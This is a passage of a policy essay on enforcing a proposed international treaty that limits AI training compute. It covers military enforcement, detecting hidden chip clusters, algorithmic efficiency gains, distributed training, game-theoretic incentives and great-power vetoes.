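Most of this is denial-based enforcement. Even the rule about declared sites is partly preparation for an attack, since Scher and colleagues note that chips in a few known places are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary".

To provide assurance, the draft requires a member that attacks to publicly identify its targets and state what would end the attack. It also forbids the member from using the attack to change a government or take territory. In July 2026, by contrast, American officials gave several incompatible reasons for a single round of strikes on Iran.

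The draft also sets a clear trigger by presuming that any unauthorized run above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence. An enforcer would not have to prove what a government intended, as Israel tried to do with Osirak. But the same presumption would apply to a company that trained an oversized weather model without permission. The draft's requirement that attacks be necessary and proportionate should protect the company, but the attacking member would judge that first, and the council would review the judgment only after the attack. The United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

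Under the draft, members agree in advance not to retaliate against a justified attack, but few governments would keep that promise after foreign aircraft had bombed them. The draft also authorizes attacks on non-members, although a treaty binds only the states that join it. Scher and colleagues justify these attacks as self-defense. Israel made the same argument for its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which the Security Council unanimously condemned.

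The paper cites Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents, but cautions that a precedent shows only that governments can take such action, not that it works. The caution is justified, because inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes.

### How quickly a state could break the limit

A training run takes as long as its total number of operations divided by the speed of the chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A cluster of N chips therefore needs

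C / (N × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) seconds

for a run of C operations:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations even sooner, in 1.2 days, because they assume 50 percent utilization and less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast.

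Their own procedure could not keep up with that. The accused has five days to explain itself and, once the council has approved an inspection, another day to open the site. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in half that time. The inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody had kept a copy of the model, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls that an unsolved problem. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. (Peter Barnett is also one of the treaty's drafters.)

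The draft makes it a violation to keep chips outside declared data centers, whatever they are used for, because a training run may last only three days but the chips have to be somewhere all year. If intelligence agencies have a 1 percent chance each day of noticing a hidden cluster, they have a 3 percent chance of noticing it during a three-day run and a 97 percent chance over a year. They can also act on what they find before any training begins. Inspectors are already present in declared data centers and can have the power cut within hours.

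A later response would still be of some use. Breaking the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would not by itself create a superintelligence, since the world already has dozens of models that large. If dangerous systems need 10²⁶ FLOP, an enforcer would have most of a year to stop a cluster of 10,000 chips from training one. A new competitor would also need skilled researchers. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. But nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and the amount falls as algorithms improve.

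### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked which parts of such a regime would fail first as forbidden runs got smaller. They expect monitoring known chips to remain possible, because inspectors can cut a data center's power as a last resort. They are also fairly confident about tracking new chips, since few factories make them. They see finding chips that are already hidden as the weak point.

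Satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data center drawing that much power needs cooling towers or large chillers, which would look odd on an ordinary building with the same floor area. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container with an air-conditioning unit outside.

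The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study by an outside researcher, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies to data centers that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

This level of detection suits some limits much better than others. One H100 at 40 percent use performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposed a limit of 10²⁵ operations, which a cluster of about 770 H100s could break within a year. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* proposed 10²⁷, which would take about 77,000 H100s.

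| Limit | Chips that could break it in a year | Could satellites alone find them? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | No |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | No |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | Borderline |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | Yes, unless the state hides them well |

Satellites could only enforce a compute limit so high that it would restrict very little. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and satellites could not enforce a limit low enough to stop such models.

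Enforcing the lower limits would depend on records and informants. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000, each able to break the 10²⁴ limit in three days. Sales records and former employees willing to talk would narrow the search. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum, but building technicians in an authoritarian country might not want to risk relying on it.

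Koopmanschap and Barten cover only detection. They don't say what would happen to a state whose hidden chips were found, or what response would deter the next state from hiding them. In the rule for when a state holds back, finding a cluster raises q, the chance of blocking the project, only if someone then shuts the cluster down. The MIRI draft provides for a shutdown, but only by letting individual members decide to use force.

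### How better algorithms wear down a fixed limit

Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. If that rate holds, in about two and a half years a training run within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

The members could lower the limit to keep up, but they would soon run into the 16-chip rule:

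| Time since the treaty began | Limit with the same effect | Chips that could break it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 13 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 2 |

Within a year, a group of chips too small to need registering could break the limit. After two years, a pair of chips in an office could do it, and inspectors can't visit every office. Either government on the council could also veto a lower limit, and might be tempted to if its companies were doing well under the existing one.

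The decline could be slower or much faster than this. Barnett cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains from threefold to sixtyfold. At threefold, the rate Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025, legal runs could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs after about four years, compared with just over one year at sixtyfold. Evidence from 2026 suggests a rate at the faster end of Scher and colleagues' assumption or beyond it. Anthropic has advanced the frontier with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, and its chief executive believes efficiency now improves more than sixfold a year. The treaty would probably become ineffective sooner than its drafters expected.

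The draft treaty bans research on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI and on faster AI chips, but allows research on specific uses such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues admit they dislike this ban but think a limit on chips would fail without it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place foreign auditors in the riskiest organizations.

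That is a manageable number of people to watch, and a secret program would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. But a good idea can come from someone who isn't on the list, and a government can refuse to let foreigners interview its military scientists.

AI may also do the research. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that those models could not do much to advance AI research. A year later, Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If he is right, the members would have to control what people do with finished models as well as what they train. Barnett points out that this is much harder, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, well below any practical limit for registration.

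### Training spread over many small sites

Distributed training reduces the exchange of results between chips, so distant sites can share one training run over the internet. A hundred sites with 16 chips each, all too small to need registering, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, or in 36 days if the slower connections halved their efficiency.

The draft forbids linking small sites in this way. It also bans research on the technique and limits how much memory an unregistered cluster may have, since large models need a lot of it. Barnett suggests that governments could tighten the memory limit, lower the 16-chip limit or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He warns that a skilled violator might disguise the traffic, and that a government running the project could tell its internet providers not to report it. AI companies continue to publish better methods for distributed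 training.

The best chance of catching such a project may come when it buys its chips. At the 2025 price, 1,600 H100s would cost about $50 million, and the buyer would have to avoid leaving sales records that investigators could follow. Tracing sales would not work for chips that a government hid before the treaty began.

Distributed training would also make force less useful. Bombing one large data center stops the run, at least until the developer finds other chips. If the run is spread across a hundred small sites, bombing half of them only makes it take about twice as long, and the enforcer would first have to find fifty ordinary-looking buildings.

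### Whether shared fear would be enough

All of this assumes that states would want to cheat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that governments that understood superintelligence would have little reason to cheat. Katzke and Futerman reason that anyone who thinks it would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to risk war and the loss of control over the AI. They add that even a democracy that won the race might not remain one, because a few people would control the system.

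They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects its rival to do the same. In their numerical example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability c, holding back is worth 10c and racing is worth 2c + (1 − c). Holding back is better whenever c is above about 11 percent, so even poor inspections might provide enough confidence.

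This depends heavily on the value a government places on racing alone. A government that trusted its engineers to control a superintelligence might put that value at 9 instead of 2, and it would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent sure that its rival would too. If it put the value at 11, it would race whatever its rival did. The argument is therefore strongest for governments that already share MIRI's fears.

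The argument that fear will restrain states also applies better to superintelligence than to the treaty's actual limit. A government could be terrified of superintelligence and still see little danger in a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since DeepSeek trained one in 2024 without causing a catastrophe. It would also have ordinary commercial reasons to want a slightly better model than the treaty allowed. Fear may keep states from building superintelligence, but a low limit is meant to stop them well before that point.

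Barnett thinks a treaty would probably need credible deterrence, with military force available in extreme cases. He worries that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it, but thinks those frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably also act against others. His position is closer to Katzke and Futerman's than it first appears, because they also rely on a threat of force. They expect a country that built superintelligence to provoke a conflict, and suggest that "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". Their threat is unwritten, whereas the MIRI draft puts it in an article with conditions attached.

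A written threat is easier for a rival to interpret, but it may be harder to negotiate, because each government would have to tell its voters that it had agreed in advance to let its own data centers be bombed.

The stronger reason to prepare for enforcement is that not every state will share the fear. *The Manhattan Trap* mainly considers the United States and China, but a treaty has to restrain every state that could build the technology. If twenty states could, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of being frightened enough to comply, the chance that all of them would be is only 36 percent. A decades-long halt would also have to survive many changes of government. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that distributed training or much better algorithms would make control harder, because a secret project would no longer need an enormous data center.

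### Plan A, which would allow more and stop later

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes rapid progress in monitored data centers in the early 2030s, followed by a pause once models reach the level of human geniuses. Researchers would use the pause to work on AI safety. Inspectors would track 98.5 percent of the chips, and the plan assumes it would take states about ten years to assemble computing power that nobody can track.

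The remaining 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. If one state had them all in one place, it could exceed MIRI's limit in a little over two hours and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days. Plan A could probably tolerate this better at first. While projects in the monitored data centers were still advancing, a hidden project with a small share of the chips would be behind them and have less to gain. That protection would weaken once the pause began, because the legal projects would stop advancing while the hidden one caught up.

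In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the commentator Dave Friedman doubts that governments could build the system in time. He notes that the plan moves from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, although by the project's own assessment many of the necessary systems don't exist. He adds that the two countries would still have to trust each other's initial declarations, the inspectors, and the people who settle disputes. The objection about timing also applies to the MIRI draft, which allows even less time.

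The AI Futures Project has since suggested that it may be better to start with limits inside the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, among other options, that American companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research. Auditors inside the companies would check compliance. Because the rule limits the share of computing power that goes into better models, nobody would have to recalculate a FLOP limit every year. However, better algorithms would still speed up progress, and the auditors could check only the companies they had access to. A government can enforce such a rule within its own country through fines and courts, but no enforcer can use these against another great power.

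### Who could enforce the treaty against the United States or China

Under the MIRI draft, the council could not order sanctions against the United States or China without that country's own vote, so any action against them would fall to individual members. This protects the two most important members better than the 2015 nuclear deal protected Iran, because that deal's snapback procedure prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions.

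None of them is in a good position to use force. Attacking American or Chinese data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power, which is also a central objection to MAIM. The other great power might be able to sabotage a training run secretly, but the draft requires an attacker to explain its actions publicly as soon as security permits, so it would eventually have to admit the sabotage.

Other countries could withhold supplies. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines to the United States, Taiwan stopped selling chips and South Korea stopped selling memory, American AI companies would eventually run short of chips. But most of the world's AI chips are already in American data centers, and a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. China depends less on foreign suppliers every year, and the United States and its allies already withhold much of what it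 wants to buy.

A quick remedy would have to be in place before the violation. Scher and colleagues mention three options that they left out of their draft treaty. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a license, or put their largest data centers in third countries that could seize them.

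Mutual switches, which would let each side shut down the other's data centers, would be the most direct form of denial. Each side would hesitate to misuse this power because the other could do the same. A government that planned to cheat might first try to disable the switches in its own data centers, though inspectors would have a chance to notice. Putting the data centers in third countries is less promising now that Iranian drones have hit data centers in the Gulf.

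Without such arrangements, the main penalty for cheating would be the end of the treaty. China could resume training if it caught the United States in a forbidden run. That threat might be enough in a trust dilemma, where both governments prefer a halt to a race. But Scher and colleagues put the American lead at about six months in 2025, so an American government might think it could win the race that followed, while a Chinese government would have more reason to fear it.

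The military articles would therefore apply mostly to smaller countries. A country like Brazil or Indonesia would be joining a treaty that let either superpower block inspections on its own soil, and bomb other members' data centers and then veto any criticism. It might still join to get chips, but it would have reason to ask for better terms.

The drafters could start with the inspections, which they modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention but with its voting rule reversed. Under that convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, so neither the United States nor China can block one alone.
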